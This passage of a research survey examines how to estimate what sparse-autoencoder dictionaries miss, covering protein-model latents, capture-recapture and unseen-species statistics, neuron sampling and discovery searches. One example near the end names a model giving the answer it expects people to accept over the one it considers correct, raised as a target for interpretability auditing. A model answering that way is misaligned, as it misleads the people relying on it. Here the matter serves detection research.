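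This is fairly good evidence that a capable model can have concepts that no human list contains, but it doesn't show whether a dictionary would find them. We also can't use the filters to estimate how common such concepts are, because they discarded concepts that the student network could not learn or that applied to only one position. The vectors would still be useful for testing coverage. Someone could train a dictionary on AlphaZero and compare its latents with the vectors. The tested concepts would then not come from a human list, though they would still be a selected sample, limited to concepts that are linear and teachable.

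### How many protein latents have a known meaning?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids in the chain. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained a dictionary of 10,240 latents on each of the six layers of ESM-2, a small model of this kind. They compared the latents with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a curated database that records such things as binding sites and domains (parts of a protein with their own structure or function). They counted a latent as matching a concept if its F1 score for that concept was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins.

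Up to 2,548 latents in a layer matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with at most 46 of the model's neurons. When the researchers shuffled the model's weights and trained new dictionaries, no latents matched a concept, although hundreds still tracked individual amino acids. The matched latents covered at most 143 of the 433 concepts, about a third. We can't tell how many of the other concepts this very small model represents.

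Simon and Zou used a generous rule for recall, counting a domain as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, because counting by amino acid can understate how well a latent detects a domain. One latent fired on just two positions in a domain hundreds of amino acids long, and never outside that domain. Its recall was 0.011 when counted by amino acid and 1 under their rule.

Across layers, fewer than 20 percent of the latents match a Swiss-Prot label. The rest could be concepts that the database lacks, fragments of concepts it has, or noise. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 latents and use the descriptions to predict how strongly each would activate on new proteins. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot. Many unmatched latents therefore seem to respond to something describable. One detects a type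 of helix that Swiss-Prot does not annotate. But this is weaker evidence than the correlation suggests, because the describing model was also given the database's information about each protein, and partly randomized dictionaries for language models received good descriptions too.

The proportion of latents with a known meaning depends heavily on the standard used. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, trained dictionaries of the same size on the same model. They tested whether each latent's firing was related to labels from InterPro, a larger collection of databases, or to the local shape of the protein chain. About 56 percent of latents had a statistically significant relationship with whole-protein InterPro labels, and 84 to 94 percent had one with shape. But most of the relationships with shape were weak.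 Even in the best layer, shape predicted firing moderately well or better (an average precision above 0.3, where guessing gives about 0.01) for only about 17 percent of all latents.

Some of the apparent novelty is finer detail within known concepts. Setlur and colleagues describe four latents that share one InterPro label for a domain found in certain enzymes but fire on different parts of that domain. These parts are unlabeled but not unfamiliar to biologists. If most unmatched latents are like this, labeled concepts may be a better guide to them than the low match rate suggests.

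More labels don't necessarily close the gap. *RumiFold* (2026) used 9,276 concepts and a different matching rule on a newer protein model, and labeled 13.7 percent of the active latents, against 1.1 percent for an untrained dictionary. Most of the labeled latents detect a particular family or domain. The 13.7 percent is a lower bound, because the scoring treats a missing annotation as proof that the concept is absent. Suppose a latent fires on every true case and nowhere else, but the database has recorded only a share $s$ of those cases. Its measured precision is then $s$ and its measured recall is 1, so

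$$F_1 = \frac{2s}{1+s}$$

This falls below 0.5 when $s$ is less than a third, so a perfect latent would fail Simon and Zou's threshold for any concept that annotators recorded in fewer than a third of the proteins that have it.

### Missing annotations and later labels

This problem can also be useful, because an apparent false alarm may reveal a label missing from the database. Simon and Zou found a latent that fires on one amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Swiss-Prot label, and InterPro listed a Nudix motif for the exception. Another latent suggested a missing label for a peptidase S1 domain, which InterPro also confirmed. A third suggested binding sites in a group of bacterial enzymes, but nobody had yet verified them.

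These cases show that some recorded false positives were correct, so scores against Swiss-Prot understate precision. In the first two, the confirmation was already in another database rather than coming from later experiments. The concepts were not new either, since biologists already knew what a Nudix box was and the latent activated on one more example of it.

To test a dictionary on new concepts, researchers would freeze it, wait for biologists to define motifs that were in no database when it was frozen, and then score it on them. Nobody could have tuned the dictionary on these motifs or dropped them from the test for being awkward. Biologists could still add many motifs. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that a database of short functional patterns held only about 350 curated motifs by 2025, because identifying one by experiment is slow.

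Suppose the dictionary captured 70 percent of the old concepts and 50 percent of the new ones. If the new ones were typical of everything still unlabeled, the ratio formula would imply that people had been about 2.3 times as likely to label a captured concept as a missed one. We could then estimate the selection bias directly instead of having to assume it.

The newly labeled concepts would probably not be fully typical of unknown ones. Biologists tend to label first what resembles something they know or matters for medicine, and some now use protein language models to suggest annotations, which would favor concepts those models represent well. Still, the later list is a different selection from the earlier one, and a large drop in coverage between the two would be hard to dismiss.

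Confirmed suggestions are more strongly selected. Researchers check a protein because a latent fired on it, so a concept with no latent never produces a case to check. Even a perfect record of confirmations would therefore measure precision, not coverage. Authors also choose which examples to present, and these can look much tidier than the latent's performance on other data. For example, a dictionary for the DNA model Evo 2 was reported to contain a latent for prophages (viral DNA that has inserted itself into a bacterium's genome). *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for prophage detection, tested this latent on further genomes and found that it fired cleanly in some and noisily in others. Its predictions had a respectable average correlation of 0.636 with the truth, compared with 0.680 for a trained classifier on the same model.

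Another approach is to hide existing labels. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 latents for a much larger protein model. They left out one subclass of enzymes at a time, trained a classifier on the others, and tested whether it assigned the left-out enzymes to the right one of seven broad classes. It did so 47.7 percent of the time, compared with 14.3 percent for guessing and 26.6 percent for a classifier that used short stretches of the sequence. So the latents carry information about types of enzyme that were not in the classifier's training data.

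However, the test withheld these proteins only from the classifier, so the model and its dictionary could have learned from them. The test measures how well latents jointly recover a broad category, not whether any one of them would lead someone to the new subclass. Hu and colleagues also list 169,859 groups of uncharacterized proteins as possible enzymes, but they chose these groups by keywords in existing domain annotations, not by using the dictionary.

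For part of their work, Setlur and colleagues computed the shape around every amino acid instead of using human labels. They tested the latents on protein families from environmental DNA, which often have no annotations. Up to 91 percent of the latents fired on some of these proteins, but shape predicted the firing well for at most 420 of the 10,240 latents in a layer. Another AI system predicted the structures, and its predictions were less reliable for these proteins.

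### Do models converge on human concepts?

A more general argument for trusting labeled concepts is that human concepts are useful because they pick out real regularities. For example, a chess player who thinks about king safety predicts games better than one who doesn't. A model trained to predict the same world should find the same regularities, and a more capable model should find more of them. If so, labeled concepts are a good sample of what any competent system would learn.

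Several findings support this. The game models learned to represent the board from moves alone. The protein dictionaries matched well over a hundred concepts that biologists had established by other means, and the matches disappeared when the weights were shuffled. Schut and colleagues also cite earlier research that found human-like concepts even in AlphaZero, which had no human examples to imitate.

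But this evidence concerns whether models have human concepts. It doesn't show whether most of a model's concepts are human, which is what extrapolation from labeled concepts depends on. A model could contain every concept in Swiss-Prot and ten times as many others, and probing for human concepts would miss the others. Schut and colleagues compared activations without using labels. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from human games spanned 7,857, although the raw positions were about equally varied. The difference is only 5 percent, and dimensions are a crude proxy for concepts, but convergence would not predict that AlphaZero's games would span more dimensions.

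Hewitt and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that people and machines have different concepts. They conclude that existing words are not enough to understand AI. They treat interpretability as a communication problem and propose inventing words for human concepts we want to teach machines and machine concepts we need to learn. A good new word should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. To demonstrate this, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes them more varied.

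Those examples show that a model can learn a new word for something people already understand, but not that machine concepts without human equivalents are common, which is the premise that matters for coverage. The AlphaZero study is better evidence for that premise. It also counts against the strongest version of the view, since grandmasters learned some of the concepts from a few examples without any new words.

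Both sides could be partly right: models may share our broad concepts but divide them more finely or combine them differently. The chess and protein latents mostly fit this description. If so, labeled concepts would tell us about many unlabeled concepts of a similar kind, but a dictionary's score on "pin" or on a whole protein domain would still be a poor estimate of how well it captures the parts of that concept. Labels would also still be biased toward common concepts, even if models and humans converged on the same ones.

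## Estimating what a dictionary misses without labeled concepts

Every human list of concepts is biased in some way, so researchers have also looked for evidence that doesn't depend on such a list. The simplest approach is to train a second dictionary on the same model and compare the two. If each dictionary contains only some of the model's features, the overlap between them may indicate how many features are missing from both.

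### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the latents of two dictionaries one to one, once to match the encoder directions as closely as possible and once to match the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of them, while two of about 33,000 for the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42 percent.

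Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake from a similar overlap. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and make a second catch. If 30 percent of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch was presumably about 30 percent of the lake. For two dictionaries of $n$ latents that share $m$ of them, the same reasoning gives

$$N = \frac{n \times n}{m} = \frac{n^2}{0.3\,n} \approx 3.3\,n$$

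The Llama layer would then have about 437,000 features. One dictionary would cover 30 percent of them, and the two together would cover 51 percent.

This capture-recapture estimate is correct only if every feature is equally easy to find, the two runs find features independently, and every latent matches a real feature. Suppose instead that feature $j$ has probability $p_j$ of getting a latent in any one run. The expected number of latents is then the sum of the $p_j$, and the expected number shared is the sum of the $p_j^2$, so the method estimates

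$$\frac{\left(\sum_j p_j\right)^2}{\sum_j p_j^2} = \frac{N}{1 + v^2}$$

where $v$ is the standard deviation of the probabilities divided by their mean. Any variation in how easy features are to find makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose both dictionaries always find the same $0.2n$ easy features and fill their other $0.8n$ latents at random from $6.4n$ harder ones. They will share $0.2n + 0.1n = 0.3n$ latents, and the method will again give $3.3n$, although there are $6.6n$ features.

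Latents that match no real feature make the estimate too high. If half of each dictionary's latents are accidents of training that never recur, each dictionary has found only $0.5n$ features. If the two dictionaries share $0.3n$ of these, the correct total is $0.25n^2 / 0.3n \approx 0.8n$, a quarter of the original estimate.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, which makes it possible to check the equal-chances assumption. If every feature had a 42 percent chance of appearing in each run, only $0.58^8$, or about 1.3 percent, of one dictionary's latents would be missing from all eight others, but about 35 percent were.

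Very different numbers of features could explain this result. If the 35 percent match no real feature, the remaining latents imply a total of only about $1.0n$, or 33,000 features. If they instead match real features that each run has a 1 percent chance of finding, there must be about $35n$ such features for each run to find $0.35n$ of them, which brings the total to about 1.2 million. Both explanations fit the 42 percent agreement between two runs and the roughly one third of latents still unmatched after nine.

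Other evidence from the same study doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. The latents that fired most often tended to appear in all nine dictionaries and those that fired least often in only one, as we would expect if rare features are hard to find. However, many unshared latents fired more often than typical shared ones. Unshared latents had worse automatic descriptions on average, but some, such as a latent for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had good ones. This is only weak evidence that some unshared latents aren't accidents, since latents in partly random dictionaries can get good descriptions too.

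A third possibility is that the dictionaries divide up the same information differently. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite supporting evidence from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur from run to run. For instance, two dictionaries might cover the same loop with different latents. The unmatched latents would then be neither accidents nor newly found features, and their number would be a poor measure of what either dictionary missed.

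Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries agree with each other less than smaller ones do, which also contradicts the assumption of a fixed list of equally findable features. If there were $N$ such features, two dictionaries of $n$ latents each should share a fraction $n/N$ of them, so agreement should rise with size. Agreement also depends on the dictionary's design, as dictionaries trained with the older sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

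Even a perfect version of the method would count only features that some run has a chance of finding. If every run misses a feature for the same reason, training more dictionaries the same way won't reveal it. Comparing dictionaries that are likely to fail for different reasons would be more informative than comparing ones that differ only in their random seed.

### Agreement and the amount of training data

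Ghosh and colleagues studied how much data a dictionary needs. They trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million, using the same strict definition of a shared latent. The last column applies the capture-recapture formula to their results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Design | Training tokens | Latents shared with the reference | Implied number of features |
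|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 2.2% | $45n$ |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 16.9% | $5.9n$ |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 28.9% | $3.5n$ |
| ReLU | 5 million | 28.4% | $3.5n$ |
| ReLU | 25 million | 41.1% | $2.4n$ |
| ReLU | 50 million | 47.3% | $2.1n$ |

The model is the same in every row, so the number of features can't have fallen from $45n$ to $2.1n$. Low agreement partly reflects unfinished training. These figures also aren't directly comparable with those for different seeds, because the runs probably started from the same random weights, which would make them agree more. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were different.

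Despite the low figures, most of the latents had a recognizable counterpart, though it pointed in a rather different direction. For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner for 67 percent of latents, and the average similarity of the paired decoder directions was 0.45.

Dictionaries trained on less data also did about as well as the reference when a probe could use only the single best latent for a labeled concept. So two dictionaries can score similarly on labeled concepts even when they share very few latents by the strict definition. If the unshared latents correspond to different features, we can learn little from those scores about which unlabeled features each dictionary contains.

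### What a larger dictionary adds

A larger dictionary can show some of what a smaller one misses. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) inserts latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, a method called stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the latent adds information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller dictionary already represented that information, and the added latent duplicates it.

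They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2 Small. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had a similarity below 0.7 to their closest match in the smaller one, and these latents tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and its closest match had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger one's was 0.29 higher. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionary lacked something specific, and no one had to think of the phrase in advance.

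The other 879 latents had a close match, but the smaller dictionary has only 768 latents, so some must share a match. Part of the larger dictionary's extra capacity therefore goes into finer versions of what the smaller one already had. Some of its latents also resemble several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can represent every colored shape with six latents, two of which fire at a time. A larger one can use nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one fires at a time, but the three extra latents represent no new colors or shapes.

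To see how common such combinations are, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to reconstruct each direction in a dictionary of 49,152 latents from about four entries in a list of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so they miss much of what distinguishes the latents.

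A small dictionary without an Einstein latent may still recover the concept by combining its latents for scientists, Germany and fame, as with New York City in the toy example. Counting the latents that a larger dictionary adds will therefore overstate how many features the smaller one misses, if we don't count combinations as features. The count can also be too low, because the larger dictionary is incomplete too. The 1,536-latent dictionary revealed the gap for "make sure" only because it had learned that phrase.

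### Counting unseen species

Capture-recapture uses only the overlap between two catches. A more detailed method uses how often each species turned up in one long sample. In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya and counted how many species he had caught once, twice and so on. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2016), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, reproduce the counts:

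| Times caught | Number of species, in the same order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 118, 44, 29, 20, 20, 12, 6, 6 | 255 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14 | 74, 24, 22, 19, 15, 14, 12 | 180 |

So Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. He asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Suppose that a species turns up $\lambda$ times in two years on average, and that catches occur independently at a steady rate. The chance of catching none in two years is $e^{-\lambda}$. The chance that the species is absent from the first two years but appears in the next two is therefore

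$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda}\right) = e^{-\lambda}\lambda - e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^2}{2!} + e^{-\lambda}\frac{\lambda^3}{3!} - \dots$$

The first term on the right is the chance of catching the species exactly once in two years, the second is the chance of catching it exactly twice, and so on. Added up over all species, each term becomes the expected number of species caught that many times, which Corbet's table estimates. The unknown $\lambda$ of each species is no longer needed, and the expected number of new species is

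$$118 - 74 + 44 - 24 + 29 - \dots + 6 = 255 - 180 = 75$$

The statisticians I. J. Good and George Toulmin published this estimator in 1956. Unlike capture-recapture, it allows some species to be much rarer than others. But it is unreliable when the new sample is much larger than the first, because for a new sample $t$ times as large, the formula multiplies the number of species caught $i$ times by $t^i$. For four more years of trapping ($t = 2$), the last term alone would be $2^{15} \times 6$, or about 197,000 species, so small chance variations in the counts would dominate the estimate.

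Orlitsky and colleagues showed that smoothed versions of the formula can extrapolate further, up to a multiple of the original sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size, and that no method can do fundamentally better for every population. Increasing a sample from 10 million to 10 billion raises this logarithm only from about 16 to 23. Estimating the total number of species also requires assuming a limit on how rare a species can be. Nobody knows this limit for a language model's features, some of which may represent individual coffee shops, so these statistics can't produce a trustworthy total.

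### Several features in one observation

A butterfly belongs to one species, but a passage of text can contain many features. Ayed, Battiston and colleagues (2019), in *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models*, adapted an older estimator to this situation. Let feature $j$ appear in each observation with probability $p_j$. After $n$ observations, the expected number of features in the next one that have not appeared before is

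$$\sum_j p_j (1 - p_j)^n$$

The expected number of features that have appeared exactly once is

$$\sum_j n\,p_j (1 - p_j)^{n-1}$$

Dividing the second sum by $n$ gives almost exactly the first when $n$ is large. The estimate is therefore the number of features seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. We would get the same estimate by removing each observation in turn, counting the features that disappear from the record, and averaging the counts.

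If researchers examine a million passages and find 50,000 features that appear only once, they should expect 0.05 new features in the next passage. If an average passage contains 500 features, one occurrence in 10,000 would be of a feature they had never seen, but there could still be millions of unseen features. Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show for ordinary species sampling that the expected share of occurrences that belong to unseen species depends almost entirely on how often the known species turned up, so we can estimate it without knowing how many species exist.

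The formula requires independent observations. Neighboring tokens are not independent, since a feature for a court case may appear throughout a legal document. Randomly drawn documents would be more suitable observations than single tokens.

### What could count as an observation?

The harder problem is to record which features each document contains. If researchers use the dictionary for this and record which latents fire, they will be estimating how many latents have yet to fire. That estimate will be zero once every latent has fired several times, even if the dictionary misses millions of features. To estimate how many features it misses, researchers would need a complete record of the features the model uses in each document, obtained without the dictionary, and no current method provides one.

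We could instead treat each training run as an observation and the latents it finds as its features. The nine runs by Paulo and Belrose come close to meeting the formula's requirements because they used independent seeds. About $0.35n$ latents in each run appeared in no other, so about $9 \times 0.35n$ were seen exactly once. Dividing by nine gives $0.35n$, so a tenth run should add about 11,500 latents that none of the first nine had. This is a reasonable prediction about further training runs, but it is uncertain as an estimate of missing features because it is unclear what the unmatched latents are.

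Ecologists, linguists and geneticists have used unseen-species estimators for decades, and Ayed and colleagues tested theirs on human genetic variants. Paulo and Belrose collected suitable data for dictionaries, but instead of applying such an estimator, they fitted a curve to the share of latents found in only one run. The best fit levels off above zero, so it predicts that some latents would remain unmatched however many dictionaries they trained. If so, either some latents match no feature, or there are far too many features to find in a practical number of runs.

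### The unexplained part of the activation

Every dictionary leaves part of the activation unexplained, and researchers can measure this residual exactly. It is tempting to treat a dictionary that explains 80 percent of the variance as one that has found 80 percent of the concepts. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Engels, Smith and Tegmark explain why the two can be very different. They model the residual as a sum of three parts:

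$$x - \hat{x} = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

Absent features are those with no latent in the dictionary. The dense part is anything in the activation that a few directions can't express, such as noise. The introduced error comes from the dictionary itself, for example when a latent fires too weakly or its direction is slightly off.

To separate these parts, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map to predict the residual from the original activation. The map should predict absent features and the dense part fairly well, but not the introduced error, because the encoder is nonlinear. Across dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, it predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the residual. In the middle layers of the Gemma models, the predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, but the unpredictable part stayed about the same size.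 Larger dictionaries presumably learned some of the absent features but introduced about as much error as smaller ones.

The two parts also differ in content. When Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on each part separately, the one for the predictable part reconstructed its data better, leaving 54 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 59 percent for the other. Its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on interpretability. The differences are modest, so the separation is probably far from clean. A check on artificial data supported the method when the data came from a real dictionary's latents, but the method failed on sums of random directions.

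We could not infer the number of absent features even if we knew how much of the residual they caused. A feature that occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens with strength $s$ contributes about $p s^2$ to the average squared error if the dictionary omits it. At equal strength, one missing feature that occurs on a tenth of tokens adds as much error as 100,000 that each occur on one token in a million. A dictionary could therefore lower its residual substantially by learning one common feature while still missing nearly all the rare ones, as some did on the synthetic data with uneven frequencies.

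Researchers could use the residual to choose which passages to read. Engels and colleagues found that the tokens a small dictionary reconstructs badly are largely the ones that larger dictionaries also reconstruct badly. This suggests that dictionaries share weaknesses, which would violate the independence assumption behind capture-recapture, although the dense part and introduced error could explain some of the pattern. Reading a random sample of badly reconstructed passages might reveal these shared weaknesses without requiring a list of concepts. But it would favor features that are strong or occur with many others, and it might miss rare, weak features. A second dictionary trained on the residual could find some of these features, but only those that this kind of dictionary can learn.

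### Random neurons as a source of concepts

Researchers can list all of a model's neurons and draw a random sample from them, which nobody can do with concepts. The traditional objection is that most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things, so a sample of neurons would not be a sample of concepts. Several recent studies dispute this.

Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how one defines a single job and how heavily one weighs weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to sea voyages and steam engines in general.

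Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, support this with experiments on a related model. Given a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is an easy comparison, since random text rarely resembles the passages that activate the neuron. The descriptions worked better for strong activations than for weak ones, and the researchers acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

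*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study, is often grouped with these but has a narrower main finding. It found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. The study also shows that a neuron's meaning depends on whether we describe its inputs or its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" when the text concerns John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and also when it concerns the Gospel writer. The neuron therefore has two unrelated meanings if we describe its inputs but only one if we describe its output.

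If most neurons have a function that people can describe, researchers could use them to test a dictionary trained on the same layer. They would draw 400 poles at random, describe what each one does, and check by a stated criterion whether the dictionary captures it. The estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Poles that nobody can describe would add little uncertainty. If they made up 4 percent of the total and the dictionary captured 70 percent of the rest, its coverage of all poles would be between 67 and 71 percent, depending on how much of that 4 percent it captured.

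Sampling neurons would improve on choosing concepts from existing datasets, because nobody would decide in advance which concepts to include. But it would measure coverage of neurons, and converting that into coverage of concepts raises new problems. If ten neurons respond to football and one responds to a rare legal term, football is ten times as likely to be in the sample. Researchers could correct for this by giving each concept less weight the more neurons respond to it, provided they can identify which neurons respond to the same concept.

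A sample of neurons would never include a concept that only a combination of neurons expresses. Dictionaries became popular largely because researchers believed that most concepts were of this kind. Cammarata argues that this belief rested on misread evidence, and that a network with too few neurons uses them for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Even if that is right, the sample would leave out the finer concepts. Using neurons to judge a dictionary therefore assumes an answer to the dispute over whether neurons or dictionaries are the better guide to what a model represents.

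Critics have also questioned how far these results extend. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active on a token to predict text almost as well as the unmodified model. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so more neurons act together on each token in the larger model. A description of any one neuron therefore covers a smaller part of what the larger model is doing, though this doesn't show that the neurons are hard to describe.

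Anthropic's second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* by Shone and Dunlap (2026), tested how well neurons chosen without training on labeled examples could detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labels. Sparse dictionaries also do worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful intent, but a faulty dictionary can't explain the neurons' results, because neurons are parts of the model itself. Doing worse than a trained classifier is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has missed a feature, although the dictionaries did worse even when researchers used labels to choose their latents.

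### Using a dictionary to find gaps in the tests

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, uses a dictionary to look for gaps in language model benchmarks, whereas the methods described so far look for gaps in the dictionary itself. Their method, Competency Gaps, runs a benchmark's text through the model and records how strongly each latent fires. It adjusts for the length of each text, adds up each latent's activity over the benchmark, and divides by the average for all latents. A score near zero means that the benchmark hardly touches the latent's concept.

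They applied this to ten benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, factual knowledge and social bias, using a dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. Nine of the benchmarks missed at least 30 percent of the dictionary's concepts, but only 314 concepts (1 percent) were missing from all ten. The missing concepts included the assistant explaining its limitations, the assistant explaining why it needs more information, and the classification of products under regulations. Concepts about English football were among the best covered.

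These examples suggest that popular benchmarks neglect concepts about the assistant's own conduct, which matter to a safety auditor. The dictionary supplied the candidate concepts, so nobody had to suspect this gap beforehand. The finding relies on automatic descriptions of latents, which can be wrong. Benchmark text can also contain concepts that nobody labeled, so the 1 percent figure greatly understates how many of the dictionary's concepts lack labels.

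Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can detect gaps only for concepts the dictionary represents, which limits its use for estimating coverage. The correction for selection bias depends on the ratio $r$ of the rate at which people label concepts the dictionary captures to the rate at which they label concepts it misses. Researchers could estimate the first rate by running the 113 probing datasets through a dictionary and checking which latents match a label. The dictionary has no latents for the concepts it misses, so they would have to estimate the second rate from another source, such as a random sample of neurons.

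## Searches for unanticipated concepts and planted behaviors

Researchers can also judge a dictionary by using it to search for concepts that nobody specified in advance. Peng and colleagues argue that dictionaries are best suited to this kind of search, which explains why published results on SAEs seem to conflict. In the studies with poor results, researchers started with a concept. They asked whether a name belonged to a basketball player, or tried to make a model write about the Golden Gate Bridge or forget what it knew about biosecurity. In the studies with good results, they looked for concepts that would answer a question, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents while it adds two numbers.

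### Why discovery can succeed at low coverage

Peng and colleagues give two reasons why a flawed dictionary could still be good at discovery. First, it provides a list of candidate concepts that is short enough to search but varied enough to include some the investigator didn't expect. Second, the investigator can check a candidate without the dictionary, for example by having a language model mark the headlines that express surprise and then comparing click rates. In detection and steering, by contrast, an unreliable latent directly makes the result worse.

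The check catches false finds, but it can't recover a concept that was never on the list. Suppose that 20 concepts really do affect clicks, and that a dictionary has a 10 percent chance of containing a usable latent for each, independently of the others. The chance that it contains at least one is

$$1 - 0.9^{20} = 0.88$$

Nearly nine in ten searches could then lead to a real discovery, even though the dictionary would miss 18 of the 20 concepts on average. If only one concept matters, such as the cause of a dangerous behavior, an investigator using the same dictionary could find it only 10 percent of the time. A dictionary can therefore produce confirmed discoveries even when its coverage is very low.

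Besides whether the concept was known, the two groups of studies differ in their baselines. The detection tests compared dictionaries with probes trained on labels for the concept, while the discovery studies compared them with topic models and prompted language models, which may be easier to beat. The same five researchers wrote the main discovery study and *Position*. They don't treat the division as strict, and they cite increasingly good results for dictionaries on known concepts.

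An investigator may also be able to name a concept but have no data that isolates it. In 2025, Marks put about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value in finding unanticipated problems, but thought that most of the value lay in cases like this one. For example, a model might give the answer it considers correct or the answer it expects people to consider correct. If the two agree on every question that people can check, no labeled dataset will separate them. A dictionary might, but only if it has latents for these concepts, so coverage matters here even though the concepts are known.

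Marks had worked on a simpler case, a classifier that picked up on gender. Once the researchers knew about the problem, they could use latents to remove gender's influence without any labels for it. Later, simply deleting gendered words turned out to work well too, and Marks concluded that the task had been easier than expected. A reply to Marks questioned whether developers would often be unable to create the missing data.

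### Hypotheses from labeled text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome. They converted each text into an embedding, a single list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and trained a dictionary of roughly a thousand latents on these embeddings. A regression then selected the 20 latents that together best predicted the outcome. For each of these latents, a language model compared texts that activated it strongly with texts that activated it weakly, then wrote a description that served as a hypothesis. To test the hypotheses, another model marked which texts in a separate set fitted each description, so the final test did not use the latents.

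A poor description can make a good latent useless, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $Z = 1$ when the latent fires and $\hat{Z} = 1$ when the text fits the description. Let $S$ be the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property, ignoring its sign. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

$$S(\hat{Z}) \;\ge\; S(Z) - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z}=0],\, \Pr[Z=0])}$$

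Suppose headlines that activate a latent have a success rate 0.30 higher than other headlines. If the description matches the latent with precision and recall of at least 0.85, and each applies to at most 5 percent of headlines, using the description instead of the latent reduces this difference by at most $0.15 / 0.95 = 0.16$. Headlines that fit the description therefore have a success rate at least 0.14 higher than other headlines. The guarantee covers only latents in the dictionary, so it doesn't apply to predictive concepts that have no latent.

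The researchers applied the method to paired Upworthy headlines, Yelp restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They counted a hypothesis as significant if it still predicted the outcome in a regression that included all 20 hypotheses, with the threshold set at $p < 0.0025$ to account for the number of tests.

| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
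| Sparse dictionary | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Network trained on the outcome, then described | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Topic model | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| Prompted language model | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

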